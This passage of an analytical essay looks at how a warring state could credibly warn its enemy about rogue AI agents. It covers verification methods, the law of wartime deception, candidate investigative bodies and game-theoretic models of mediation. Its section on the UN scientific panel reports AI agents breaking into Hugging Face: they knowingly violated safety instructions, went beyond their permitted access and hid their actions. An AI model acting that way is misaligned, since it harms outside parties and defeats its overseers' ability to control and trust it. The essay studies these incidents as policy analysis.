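Bob does not learn how many marbles were in the bags because he never knew how many were already in the last two buckets. If the bags were unequal, Alice could cheat only by preparing an uneven pair of buckets that cancelled out the difference, and only if Bob happened to leave that pair until last. The chance of this is one in ten, or one in 1,000 if they did the whole procedure three times.

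In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser and colleagues proposed using the same idea to check nuclear warheads before a state dismantles them. An inspector needs to know that a warhead is real but must not learn its design. Neutrons fired through the warhead would produce an image of the inside, which the owner has to hide. The owner therefore secretly loads the detectors with a negative of the expected image. If the warhead is genuine, the negative and the neutrons add up to the same count everywhere, and the inspector sees a blank picture.

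The owner prepares two sets of detectors, one for a reference warhead and one for the warhead under test, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on each. An owner passing off a fake would need a different negative to make the fake look blank, and half the time the inspector would put that negative on the wrong object. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. In the group's computer simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead.

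Specialists from two American nuclear weapons laboratories spent a day examining the idea in September 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the way the inspector's last-minute choice made cheating risky, but pointed out that the method proves only that the objects match. If the reference warhead and all the others were empty containers, every test would succeed. The inspector therefore needs another reason to believe the reference is real, such as having seen soldiers take it off a missile and kept it under guard since.

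Westria's evidence would have the same gap. Westria could commit to a log by depositing its hash, then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the log contains 500 connections from the Carrow buildings without revealing any of its lines. The proof would be just as valid if Westria had invented the log, because it establishes only what the log contains, not whether those connections happened.

The proof would be more useful if somebody trustworthy had already vouched for the data. Suppose ten internet providers in neutral countries digitally signed their traffic records. Westria could then prove that it held a record, signed by one of the ten, of a connection from Carrow during the attack, without revealing which provider had signed it. This would protect an informant at that provider. The panel would have to trust that the provider was honest and had kept its signing key secure. A signature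 from Westria's own hidden sensor would add nothing, since Westria could make the sensor sign anything.

Marleau and colleagues also note that this kind of proof may convince only the person who took part. Bob knows that he chose the buckets at random, but somebody who reads his notes cannot rule out that he and Alice arranged the result between them. If Westria proved something to the panel in this way, Aldany could suspect that the two had colluded. Cryptographers have developed other proofs that consist of a single file anyone can check, which would suit the panel better.

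Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs still needed too much of it to be practical for checking AI at scale. But they were considering proofs about the workings of large AI models, and a statement about a few thousand log lines is far simpler.

Harack and colleagues also describe a human substitute, in which assessors study secret material in a sealed facility and send out only a yes or no. The panel could do this with Westria's intelligence, but nobody can erase what the assessors remember. Harack and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, assessors might have to live in isolation for years afterwards. It would be hard to recruit six people on those terms in an afternoon.

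### Why schemes for AI agreements give little help

Researchers have designed many ways for rival states to check compliance with an AI agreement. These schemes assume that the states distrust each other, which makes them look relevant here, but they also assume that the inspected state has consented.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would send inspectors into data centres. Most would also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities, and at first would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. If such a system had been operating in Carrow when the war began, Aldany would very likely have expelled the inspectors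 in the first week.

More technical schemes depend on the host in other ways. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can rerun an AI computation and get a bit-for-bit identical result if it knows certain details of the original set-up. That could expose some edited transcripts, because the model would not produce the altered text when given the same input. But the owner must first declare what it ran, and the verifier needs the model, so Aldany would have to hand over the inside evidence that the panel was trying to do without.

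In an arms control agreement, a state also proves something about its own computers, whereas Westria is trying to prove something about Aldany's, and Aldany has no duty to help. Harack and colleagues conclude that systems for detecting AI emergencies would need extensive access to the computations under way. They judge that states could not verify an agreement of this kind today but might be able to after five years of serious work. They also warn that an enemy could use an emergency shutdown mechanism as a weapon, which is what Aldany's general staff suspects Westria of attempting.

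Even full access to the chips would not settle who had authorised the agents. Inspectors would look for forbidden activities such as training a very large model, while the agents in Carrow may be using an ordinary model in an ordinary way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspection. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI is obeying its orders.

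One of these designs could still be useful if states installed it before a war. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way that both sides can trust. Suppose such a device in Carrow had calculated a hash of every outgoing message and stored the hashes in a neutral country. The panel could then hash a message from a Westrian company's log and look for a match. A match would show that the message had left the building, without revealing anything else that Aldany was doing there. Aldany would have had to accept the device in peacetime and leave it connected after the fighting started.

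## The law on ruses and the bodies that could investigate

Aldany's general staff would consult both its lawyers and its engineers about Westria's warning. If the law of war forbade false warnings about a rogue AI, Westria would be taking a risk by sending one, and Aldany would have slightly more reason to believe the warning it received. The law also determines which international bodies could investigate, and on what terms.

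### Ruses and perfidy

The main treaty on ruses of war is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 37 permits ruses, which it defines as acts meant to mislead an adversary or make him act recklessly, provided they break no rule of the law of armed conflict and do not invite his confidence in a protection under that law. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

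The same article defines perfidy as leading an adversary to believe that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, while intending to betray that belief. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing anyone this way. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a soldier who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help. If that happened often, soldiers would stop sparing the wounded.

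Article 38 separately forbids misusing protective signs such as the red cross and the flag of truce, and using the United Nations emblem without the UN's authorisation. Either is a violation even if nobody is hurt.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is still subject to customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of these rules, and Henckaerts lists them in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*. The rule permitting ruses is one of the oldest. *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012), a chapter of the ICRC study, traces it to the Lieber Code, which the Union army used in the American Civil War.

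| Customary rule | Content | Would a false rogue AI warning break it? |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Permits ruses that break no other rule | No |
| 58 | Forbids improper use of the white flag | Only if Westria used the flag as a pretext |
| 60 | Forbids unauthorised use of the UN emblem | Yes, if Westria forged a UN message |
| 63 | Forbids using the flags or emblems of neutral states | Yes, if Westria put a neutral state's emblem on the warning |
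| 64 | Forbids agreeing to suspend combat in order to attack by surprise | Yes, if Westria promised a pause and planned to attack during it |
| 65 | Forbids killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy | Probably not |
| 66 | Requires good faith in non-hostile contacts between commanders | Disputable |

### Why a false warning is probably lawful

A false warning is misinformation, which Article 37 lists as a permitted ruse. It would be perfidy only if it exploited a legal protection, and no rule of the law of war protects Aldany from a rogue AI or obliges Aldany to switch one off. Aldany would be acting out of fear for its own networks rather than because of any such rule.

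CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a set of invented cases from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, includes a close comparison. A state hacks its enemy's tracking system and swaps the labels of the two armies. The enemy's pilots suspend an attack because they think they are about to bomb their own troops, and many of the soldiers they were supposed to support become casualties. The centre's lawyers conclude that this is not perfidy, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from being hit by their own side. The pilots held back for a practical reason, as Aldany would if it stopped its trains.

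Deaths that a deception causes indirectly may meet the requirement of death, injury or capture. In another of the cases, a false message draws civilians onto a bridge, reinforcements cannot cross, and soldiers die in an attack on the far side. CCDCOE considers that these deaths arguably resulted from the deception. So if Westria attacked while the trains stood still, Aldany could argue that the warning had caused any deaths among its soldiers. It would still have to show that the warning had exploited a legal protection.

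States also disagree about what the customary ban on perfidy covers. According to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the American military manual suggests that a state may sometimes use perfidy to capture enemy soldiers, whereas the ICRC includes capture in the ban.

### Arguments that it is unlawful

The best argument against the lie rests on Rule 66, which allows commanders to make non-hostile contact with the enemy by any means but requires good faith when they do. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare requires scrupulous good faith in all non-hostile relations and forbids either side to take an advantage that the other did not intend to give. Westria's message looks like a non-hostile contact, since it arrives through a neutral embassy and asks for help against a shared danger. Stopped trains are certainly an advantage that Aldany did not intend to give.

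But the duty cannot cover everything that enemies tell each other. British manuals have traditionally accepted demanding surrender by falsely telling an enemy force that it is surrounded. Lawyers treat this direct lie as an ordinary ruse.

A demand for surrender is a threat, and the recipient knows that the sender wants to win. But a request to shut down an AI is more like a request for a short truce to collect the wounded, which works only if both sides can rely on it. The more Westria presents its warning as cooperation, the stronger the case for applying Rule 66. No court has decided the question, and a warning with no offer attached would probably count as a ruse.

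Another, weaker argument relies on Article 1 of the protocol. In the copy published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the article leaves people under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. A lawyer could say that a false warning about AI violates these principles because it makes later true warnings less believable. That is a good reason to want a ban, but principles this general are unlikely to override an express permission for misinformation.

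The other argument relies on the duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. If the Carrow buildings also housed a hospital's computers, a hoax designed to cut power to the buildings could break that duty even if no one fired a shot. The lie would then be unlawful because of what else was in the buildings, so Westria could avoid the problem by naming different ones.

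Before switching anything off, Aldany could easily improve its legal position by asking Westria to agree in writing to suspend attacks on the railway for the same 48 hours. If Westria made that promise intending to attack, it would violate Rule 64. A refusal would be some evidence that Westria does not truly fear the AI, since a state that did should be willing to give up two days of attacks on one railway.

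### Passing the lie through a neutral body

Suppose Westria sends Aldany a forged letter in which a UN agency confirms the warning. Using the UN emblem without permission is unlawful whatever the purpose, and CCDCOE calls the rule absolute. It is less certain how such rules apply to a digital message with no visible emblem. In the bridge case, the attackers send their false message through a hacked Red Cross app. CCDCOE's lawyers think this arguably breaks the law, partly because the app's name contains the protected words "Red Cross" and partly because the deception could damage trust in the organisation. It would not be perfidy, since the message deceived civilians rather than the enemy.

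Now suppose that Westria forges only the logs and gives them to a real UN body, whose experts believe them and send Aldany an honest endorsement on UN letterhead. The UN has authorised this use of its emblem, and Westria has not used the emblem at all. Aldany could argue that the rule exists to preserve trust in the UN and that Westria has abused that trust. But this is the case Aldany should worry about most, and the wording of Rule 60 does not cover deceiving a real UN body.

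A private organisation has even less protection, because its name and logo are not emblems under the law of war.

States could close part of this gap by creating a recognised signal for AI emergencies. CCDCOE notes that the ban on misusing protective signs already covers the distress signals established by the international telecommunications and civil aviation organisations. A much clearer rule would then apply to a state that faked the AI signal.

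Even a clear ban on fabricated warnings would help only modestly. In the earlier example of 1,000 warnings, 50 were true and 760 were fabrications. If a ban deterred half of the fabrications, 620 warnings would remain, and the chance that any one of them was true would rise from 5% to 8%. The current law probably deters fewer, so Aldany has to rely on the evidence and on whoever examines it.

### Whose consent an inquiry needs

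Investigators need a state's consent to enter its territory, but they do not need Aldany's consent to read a file that Westria has handed over or to look up public records. Aldany's consent still matters when an inquiry uses only outside evidence, because a government can easily dismiss the verdict of a body it never agreed to.

The law of war has a standing body for establishing facts, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I created it, and it began work in 1991. The participating states elect its fifteen members. It can investigate alleged grave breaches and other serious violations of the Geneva Conventions or the protocol. If both belligerents have accepted its competence in advance, either can request an inquiry. Otherwise the other side has to consent. More than 70 states have accepted its competence, but Russia withdrew its acceptance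 in 2019. WordDisk's *Geneva Protocol I* quotes Russia's complaint that states acting in bad faith might abuse the commission's powers for political purposes.

Westria's warning does not fit this mandate. Westria says that nobody in Aldany ordered the attacks, so it is not alleging a violation of the law of war. It could reword the warning as a complaint about attacks on civilian electricity companies, but it would then be accusing Aldany of a crime while asking for its cooperation.

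The commission's procedure is more useful here than its mandate. Unless the parties agree otherwise, seven people conduct an inquiry. The commission's president appoints five of them from among its members after consulting both sides, and each side appoints one more person. None of the seven may be a citizen of a country in the war. Aldany would therefore have helped choose the people whose findings it was asked to trust. The commission also keeps its findings confidential unless all the parties ask it to publish them, so Aldany could shut down two buildings without publicly admitting anything.

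Article 90 requires the commission to disclose all its evidence to both sides, who may challenge it. This is fair to an accused state, but Westria could not show the commission anything from its spies inside Aldany without Aldany seeing it too. These rules would not allow Carnegie and Carson's solution to the disclosure dilemma, which is a body that checks secret evidence and passes on only its conclusions.

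The commission carried out its first investigation in 2017, outside Article 90. On 23 April that year, an explosion in separatist-held eastern Ukraine destroyed an armoured vehicle belonging to monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), killing a paramedic and injuring two other people. The OSCE signed an agreement with the commission, which assembled a team of forensic experts. According to a summary the OSCE published in September, the experts concluded that the vehicle had hit an anti-vehicle mine that had not been laid to target the monitors in particular. The team did not say who was responsible, because the OSCE had not asked it to.

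This precedent is encouraging in some respects. The commission took on work that its founding treaty did not provide for, hired people with the skills it lacked and reported facts without assigning blame. A similar agreement with Westria and Aldany could set different rules for secret evidence. But the 2017 team examined a physical wreck at a site it could reach, and the summary was published more than four months after the explosion, while the six specialists in the Carrow case have one day.

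The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism investigates alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. It grew out of the UN missions that examined Iranian casualties in the 1980s. The General Assembly gave it a formal basis in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General can open an investigation without a vote. States nominate experts and laboratories in advance, so a team can assemble quickly. The team still needs a state's consent to enter its territory.

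This mandate does not cover a break-in by AI agents, and the General Assembly could not realistically extend it within a day. But states could create a similar roster of AI investigators whom many governments had already approved, so that Westria and Aldany would not have to argue over names in the fifth week of a war.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. No other international body has judged a case so close to the one Westria describes.

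In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio explains that researchers had warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The central finding is that all three occurred together in a real system. The UN Panel's first lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The Panel is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. It adds that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

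The brief finds that no human directed the individual steps of the attack, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's inquiry and wider research, according to a summary of the brief. The Panel did not investigate the break-in itself, so its agreement with METR is not independent confirmation. The brief also appeared two months after OpenAI had admitted responsibility. In the Carrow case, there would be no admission and no published inquiry to review.

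The UN Panel's mandate is also a problem. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the Panel synthesises existing research on AI in the non-military domain. The mandate leaves some room for interpretation, because the Panel can write briefs on any issue that concerns it and consult outside experts. But a warning between two armies about a building that schedules military trains is hard to describe as non-military.

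### Objections to the brief

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN Panel misread the case. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. They would hold the company liable, and they think talk of loss of control makes a failure of oversight look like a technical mystery. They also ask why the UN Panel chose this case for its first brief, and criticise the Panel's structure as opaque.

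Much of this dispute is about blame. Both sides can be right about the facts, since a careless owner can lose control of an agent. Aldany would care about blame because admitting to a rogue AI might also mean admitting negligence.

Tucker and colleagues also object to investigators treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions. They say the reasoning is only plausible text, shaped by the agent's training and context. The brief states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues find passages that go further, including one suggesting that agents willingly risked getting no reward to benefit the group.

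If they are right, the passages in which OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits are weaker evidence than they seem. The agents' instructions would still be good evidence because people wrote them. An investigator can compare them with the actions recorded in Hugging Face's logs without judging what an agent meant. In Carrow, Aldany's orders are therefore more valuable evidence than the agents' transcripts.

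### Is the UN Panel independent?

The UN Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague founding text that does not specify how the UN Panel should settle its rules of procedure. In the comparable bodies on climate and biodiversity, all member states meet to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

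In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues examined the UN Panel's first report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They found that the Panel's report named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It did not give the amounts or conditions, or publish the members' declarations of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They recommend itemised declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. The article discloses that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

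The criticism sharpened on 25 September, four days after the brief came out. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This does not prove that the panel's findings were biased, and the brief was unflattering to OpenAI.

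Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, is less critical of the UN's safeguards, and says that the UN assessed declarations of interest before nominating the members and agreed on remedies where necessary, including withdrawal from particular decisions. This account and the complaint in July can both be true, since the UN can check declarations without publishing them. But Aldany would have to take the UN's private check on trust too.

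Kahl writes mainly about how many posts Bengio holds. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. The board has no part in choosing grants. Kahl presents these overlaps as questions for the institutions, not as accusations. In a war involving Britain or Canada, the other side would certainly ask the same questions.

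Bengio is also a prominent advocate. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told ambassadors on 23 September that "the dangers are real and imminent" and called for licensing advanced AI. That may be good advice, but an Aldanian general could fairly wonder whether Bengio, having warned the Security Council about rogue AI, would be unusually ready to find one in Carrow.

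The vote to appoint the UN Panel's members shows how belligerents might react. It passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia and China voted in favour. The American delegate called the UN Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine, which was at war with Russia, supported the idea of the UN Panel but abstained. Its delegate explained that the expert Russia had nominated appeared to have close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

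Ukraine objected to one member out of 40, on a body that writes general reports. A belligerent would presumably be stricter about the people deciding whether it should switch off its computers. The fact-finding commission avoids this particular objection by excluding citizens of the warring countries.

### METR and the national institutes

Unlike the UN Panel, METR's staff have examined an operator's own records of a large AI break-in. But METR had no legal mandate and worked on OpenAI's terms. A state hostile to the United States would also see both METR and the OpenAI models that did most of its reading as American.

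Investigators can lose access to such models suddenly. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. A government that favoured one belligerent could use the same power to interrupt an inquiry.

National AI security institutes have similar skills and are used to handling state secrets. Britain's AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. That connection would help AISI judge Westria's file but would make it unacceptable to any enemy of Britain. AISI's own AI agents attacked outsiders in July 2026, so its staff have first-hand experience of such an incident, but a sceptical government could question their competence.

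An institute in a country with no stake in the war would be a better choice. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada also have institutes, but which ones are neutral would depend on who was fighting. A joint team from two or three institutes, including at least one from a country friendly to each belligerent, might satisfy both sides better than a single institute.

### Bodies that exist only on paper

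Bollinger and colleagues propose a new international monitor for AI loss of control, run by a federation of organisations in several countries and independent of AI developers and of any one state. It would use mainly open sources, and national institutes would help it get non-public company data. Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropic money could pay for it now, and they regard steady funding from outside the industry as the most valuable single step.

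Unlike an ad hoc team, such a monitor would have been watching before the war, so it might already know what traffic from Carrow normally looked like. If one of its member organisations were in a belligerent country, the others could carry on without it. But it could rarely establish loss of control with confidence from open sources, and the criticism of the UN Panel's donors shows that philanthropic funding does not end arguments about independence.

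Proposals for a neutral body to attribute cyberattacks date back to at least 2017, when the research organisation RAND published *Stateless Attribution*. The report recommended a global consortium of technical and policy experts from universities, companies and research groups, with no formal representation for states. The consortium would investigate major cyberattacks with the victims' help and publish its evidence and methods so that other experts could check them.

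That openness would make a finding more convincing, and it would suit the public records and third-country logs in the Carrow case, but it would be very poorly suited to Westria's secret intelligence. Excluding governments also removes the people who could order an internet provider to hand over its records. Microsoft commissioned the RAND study, and a consortium that depended on large technology companies would have to explain that dependence whenever one of their products was involved.

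The lawyers Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt examined what states might accept in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (2020). They saw less interest among states with strong intelligence services, which can already identify attackers and prefer to decide what to reveal. States without those abilities have more to gain. By this reasoning Westria, which can apparently watch two buildings in an enemy port, would be reluctant to help found such a mechanism, though it might change its mind after discovering that Aldany did not believe it.

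Both proposals would also need a mandate that goes beyond finding a culprit, since Westria says there is none.

### Comparing the candidates

| Body | Mandate | Skill with AI agents | Secrecy | Independence | Acceptability to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Commission | Violations of the law of war; other work by agreement | None of its own, but it can hire experts | Confidential findings, but both sides see all the evidence | High | Good, since each side appoints a person |
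| Secretary-General's Mechanism | Chemical and biological weapons | Little | Practised with sensitive samples | Fairly high, though states nominate the experts | Fair |
| UN Panel on AI | AI outside the military domain | High, but it reviews published work | Untested | Disputed | Doubtful if a member comes from a warring country |
| METR | None; works by invitation | Very high | Practised with company secrets | Needs developers' goodwill | Poor for a state hostile to the United States |
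| National AI institute | Set by its own government | Very high at the best | Strong, but its government may see the material | Belongs to a state | Good only if that state is neutral |
| Federated monitor (proposed) | Detecting AI loss of control | High if it can recruit | Undecided | High by design | Unknown |
| Cyber attribution consortium (proposed) | Identifying who is behind cyberattacks | High for break-ins, less so for AI | Low, because it would publish its evidence | High from states, lower from companies | Unknown |

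The bodies that know most about AI agents are the least likely to satisfy both enemies. METR, for example, is American and cannot change that. The bodies with the fairest procedures know the least about AI, but this problem is easier to solve. The fact-finding commission hired mine experts in 2017 and could hire AI investigators too.

Westria and Aldany would therefore do best to appoint their six specialists by the commission's method. Each government would name one person who was a citizen of neither country, and those two would choose the other four from METR, the institutes and similar organisations, to serve as individuals. The governments would have to replace the rule that both sides see all the evidence. They could let the specialists keep some of it secret, provided the specialists told Aldany which findings depended on it.

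The same agreement could address the lie that the law of war does not prohibit. Each side would promise not to give the specialists evidence it knew to be false, and to treat every contact with them as subject to the duty of good faith. A state that submitted forged logs would break a written promise and could no longer call the forgery an ordinary ruse. The two states would find this agreement much easier to negotiate before a war, and they would have to specify that it applied during one, because fighting suspends many treaties between enemies.

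## What theory says about when a neutral endorsement is believed

Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of when one party should believe another. Most of those discussed here describe states bargaining over territory, and none concern AI, but they help explain why Aldany might ignore Westria's warning and what kind of panel could persuade it.

### Why Westria's word is worth little

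Cheap talk is a message that has no direct effect on what either side gains or loses. It can still be informative if the two sides want the same thing, as when a stranger with no reason to lie tells you the time. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender whose interests match the receiver's can reveal everything, but a receiver learns nothing useful from a sender whose interests are exactly opposed.

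Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cases where the sender's and receiver's preferences partly align. They found that the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the message can be more informative when their preferences are more alike.

Suppose Westria knows how dangerous the AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and always wants Aldany's response to be 10 points stronger than Aldany would choose. Aldany cannot believe an exact figure, because Westria would exaggerate it. If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response, Aldany can believe at most two messages, "minor" for a danger below 30 and "serious" for anything above. Aldany then responds at 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 30, Westria would like a response of 40, which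 is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport a danger above or below 30. If Westria wanted responses at least 25 points stronger, it would always say "serious" and Aldany would learn nothing.

A shared fear of the AI narrows this gap, because Aldany also wants a strong response when the danger is serious. But Aldany worries most about the case where there is no AI. In that case Westria still wants the trains to stop and Aldany still wants them to run, so the shared fear does little to restrain Westria.

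Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states have trouble with this kind of message. In his model, one state announces which interests it would fight for, and another decides how much to take. If the announcement had any effect, the first state would always choose the wording that made the other take least, whatever its real intentions, so the other state learns nothing from it.

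In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The shared fear could deter Westria from lying if it expected to need Aldany's trust later, because a false warning now would make a true one less believable next month. Fearon accepts that reputation can make announcements informative when similar situations recur often enough, but a government in the fifth week of a war may not be thinking that far ahead.

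Westria's file is a little more credible than cheap talk, because forging logs takes skill and a forger might be caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between messages that anyone can easily fake and evidence that a sender can hide but cannot fake. The panel's job is to move Westria's file towards such evidence by making forgery harder.

### Why a mediator who only wants peace lacks credibility

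Adding a neutral party does not automatically solve the problem. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a state that is content with the status quo but does not know whether its opponent would fight to change it. A mediator has imperfect information about the opponent and can pass it on to the state, which then decides how much to concede.

If the state hears that its opponent will probably fight, it concedes more, and war becomes less likely. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore say that the opponent will probably fight, whatever the evidence. The state knows this, so it ignores the advice.

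A mediator can be strongly tempted to lie. In one of Kydd's numerical examples, the opponent is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to fight, and the mediator's information is right 60% of the time. Suppose it suggests that the opponent is unwilling. If the mediator reports this honestly and the state believes the report, the chance of war is 20%, but if the mediator lies, the state concedes more and the chance falls to about 3%. In this example, a mediator who minds war as much as the state does will be honest only if the mediator also takes the state's side on the disputed issue and cares about it roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as the state does.

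Kydd compares two real mediators. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The ruler replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathized with Britain, so he would have had reason to say the same thing even if it were false.

In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms. A Russian source later recalled warning Milošević to take a ground attack seriously. Kydd argues that Serbia believed Russia because Russia was on its side and would not have urged an unnecessary concession. Kydd also cites a rival view that Russia no longer supported Milošević and the threat of invasion mattered little. Two cases chosen to illustrate a theory are weak evidence for it, but the reasoning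 applies closely to Carrow.

### Experts who fear AI more than a false alarm

The six specialists might not care who wins the war, but they probably care a great deal about uncontrolled AI. Suppose one of them thinks missing a rogue AI would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown in Carrow. This specialist would favour a shutdown whenever the chance of a rogue AI was above about 1%. Aldany's general staff put that chance at 5% before anyone examined the file, so a specialist who started from the same figure would endorse the warning even if the file contained nothing persuasive.

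Aldany would have to discount the endorsement. If such a panel endorsed 95% of true warnings and 80% of false ones, its endorsement would raise Aldany's belief that a warning is true from 5% to only 6%. Even honest specialists might endorse this many false warnings, because they may think that caution requires it. But Aldany wants to know what the evidence shows and can decide for itself how cautious to be.

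The panel could reduce the problem by reporting how likely each part of the warning is to be true, without recommending a shutdown. This would make any exaggeration easier to spot, though the specialists would still know what a high number was likely to cause.

Kydd's reasoning also suggests that Aldany should listen most closely to a specialist from a country that would suffer if Aldany's trains stopped. If even that specialist thinks the warning is true, it probably is. But the specialist must not care only about Aldany's war effort, because such a person might reject a true warning.

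Such people may be hard to find. Kydd points out that Haig understood British intentions because of his long association with British officials, which had also made him sympathetic to them. Westria faces a similar difficulty, since the specialist Aldany trusts most is the one Westria would least like to show its secret intelligence to.

### What counts as impartial

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. He and Kydd define neutrality differently, which explains the apparent contradiction between their results. Kydd's unbiased mediator cares only about avoiding war, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers an outcome between the two settlements under consideration. They agree that a mediator who cares only about avoiding war is ineffective.

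In Carrow, a specialist who was impartial in Rauchhaus's sense would consider both an unnecessary shutdown and a missed rogue AI serious harms. Caring about both is a better qualification than simply having no connection with either country. However, Rauchhaus models bargaining before a war and notes that bargaining during one needs more study. Kydd's model allows for bargaining both before and during a war.

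Studies of real conflicts are inconclusive. Kydd cites research by Patrick Regan that associated neutral interventions with longer conflicts than biased ones. Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, examined attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005 and found that balanced efforts improved the chance of an agreement. This finding gives some support to a panel with members from countries friendly to each side. But mediators in civil wars often do much more than provide information, and an agreement does not show that anyone believed a particular report.

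A mediator can also have a selfish reason to be honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have more to lose from deception because their countries' media are more likely to expose it. An organisation that expects to examine future warnings would have a similar reason to be careful, because its error could be exposed if Aldany later searched the Carrow machines and found no AI. A one-time team of six would have only its members' individual reputations to protect.

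### What the panel knows that Aldany does not

Kydd and Rauchhaus both assume the mediator has some independent information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider mediators who know only what the two sides tell them. They prove that if states are uncertain about each other's costs of fighting and neither can be forced to settle, such a mediator achieves nothing the states could not achieve by talking directly.

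In their example, two states are bargaining over a prize worth 1. The first does not know whether war would cost its opponent 0.1 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely. If *p* is the first state's chance of winning a war, it can make a cautious demand of *p* + 0.1, which either type of opponent would accept, or a bold demand of *p* + 0.5, which only the high-cost type would accept. War costs the first state 0.1, so the bold demand earns *p* + 0.2 on average, and the state chooses it despite a 50% risk of war.

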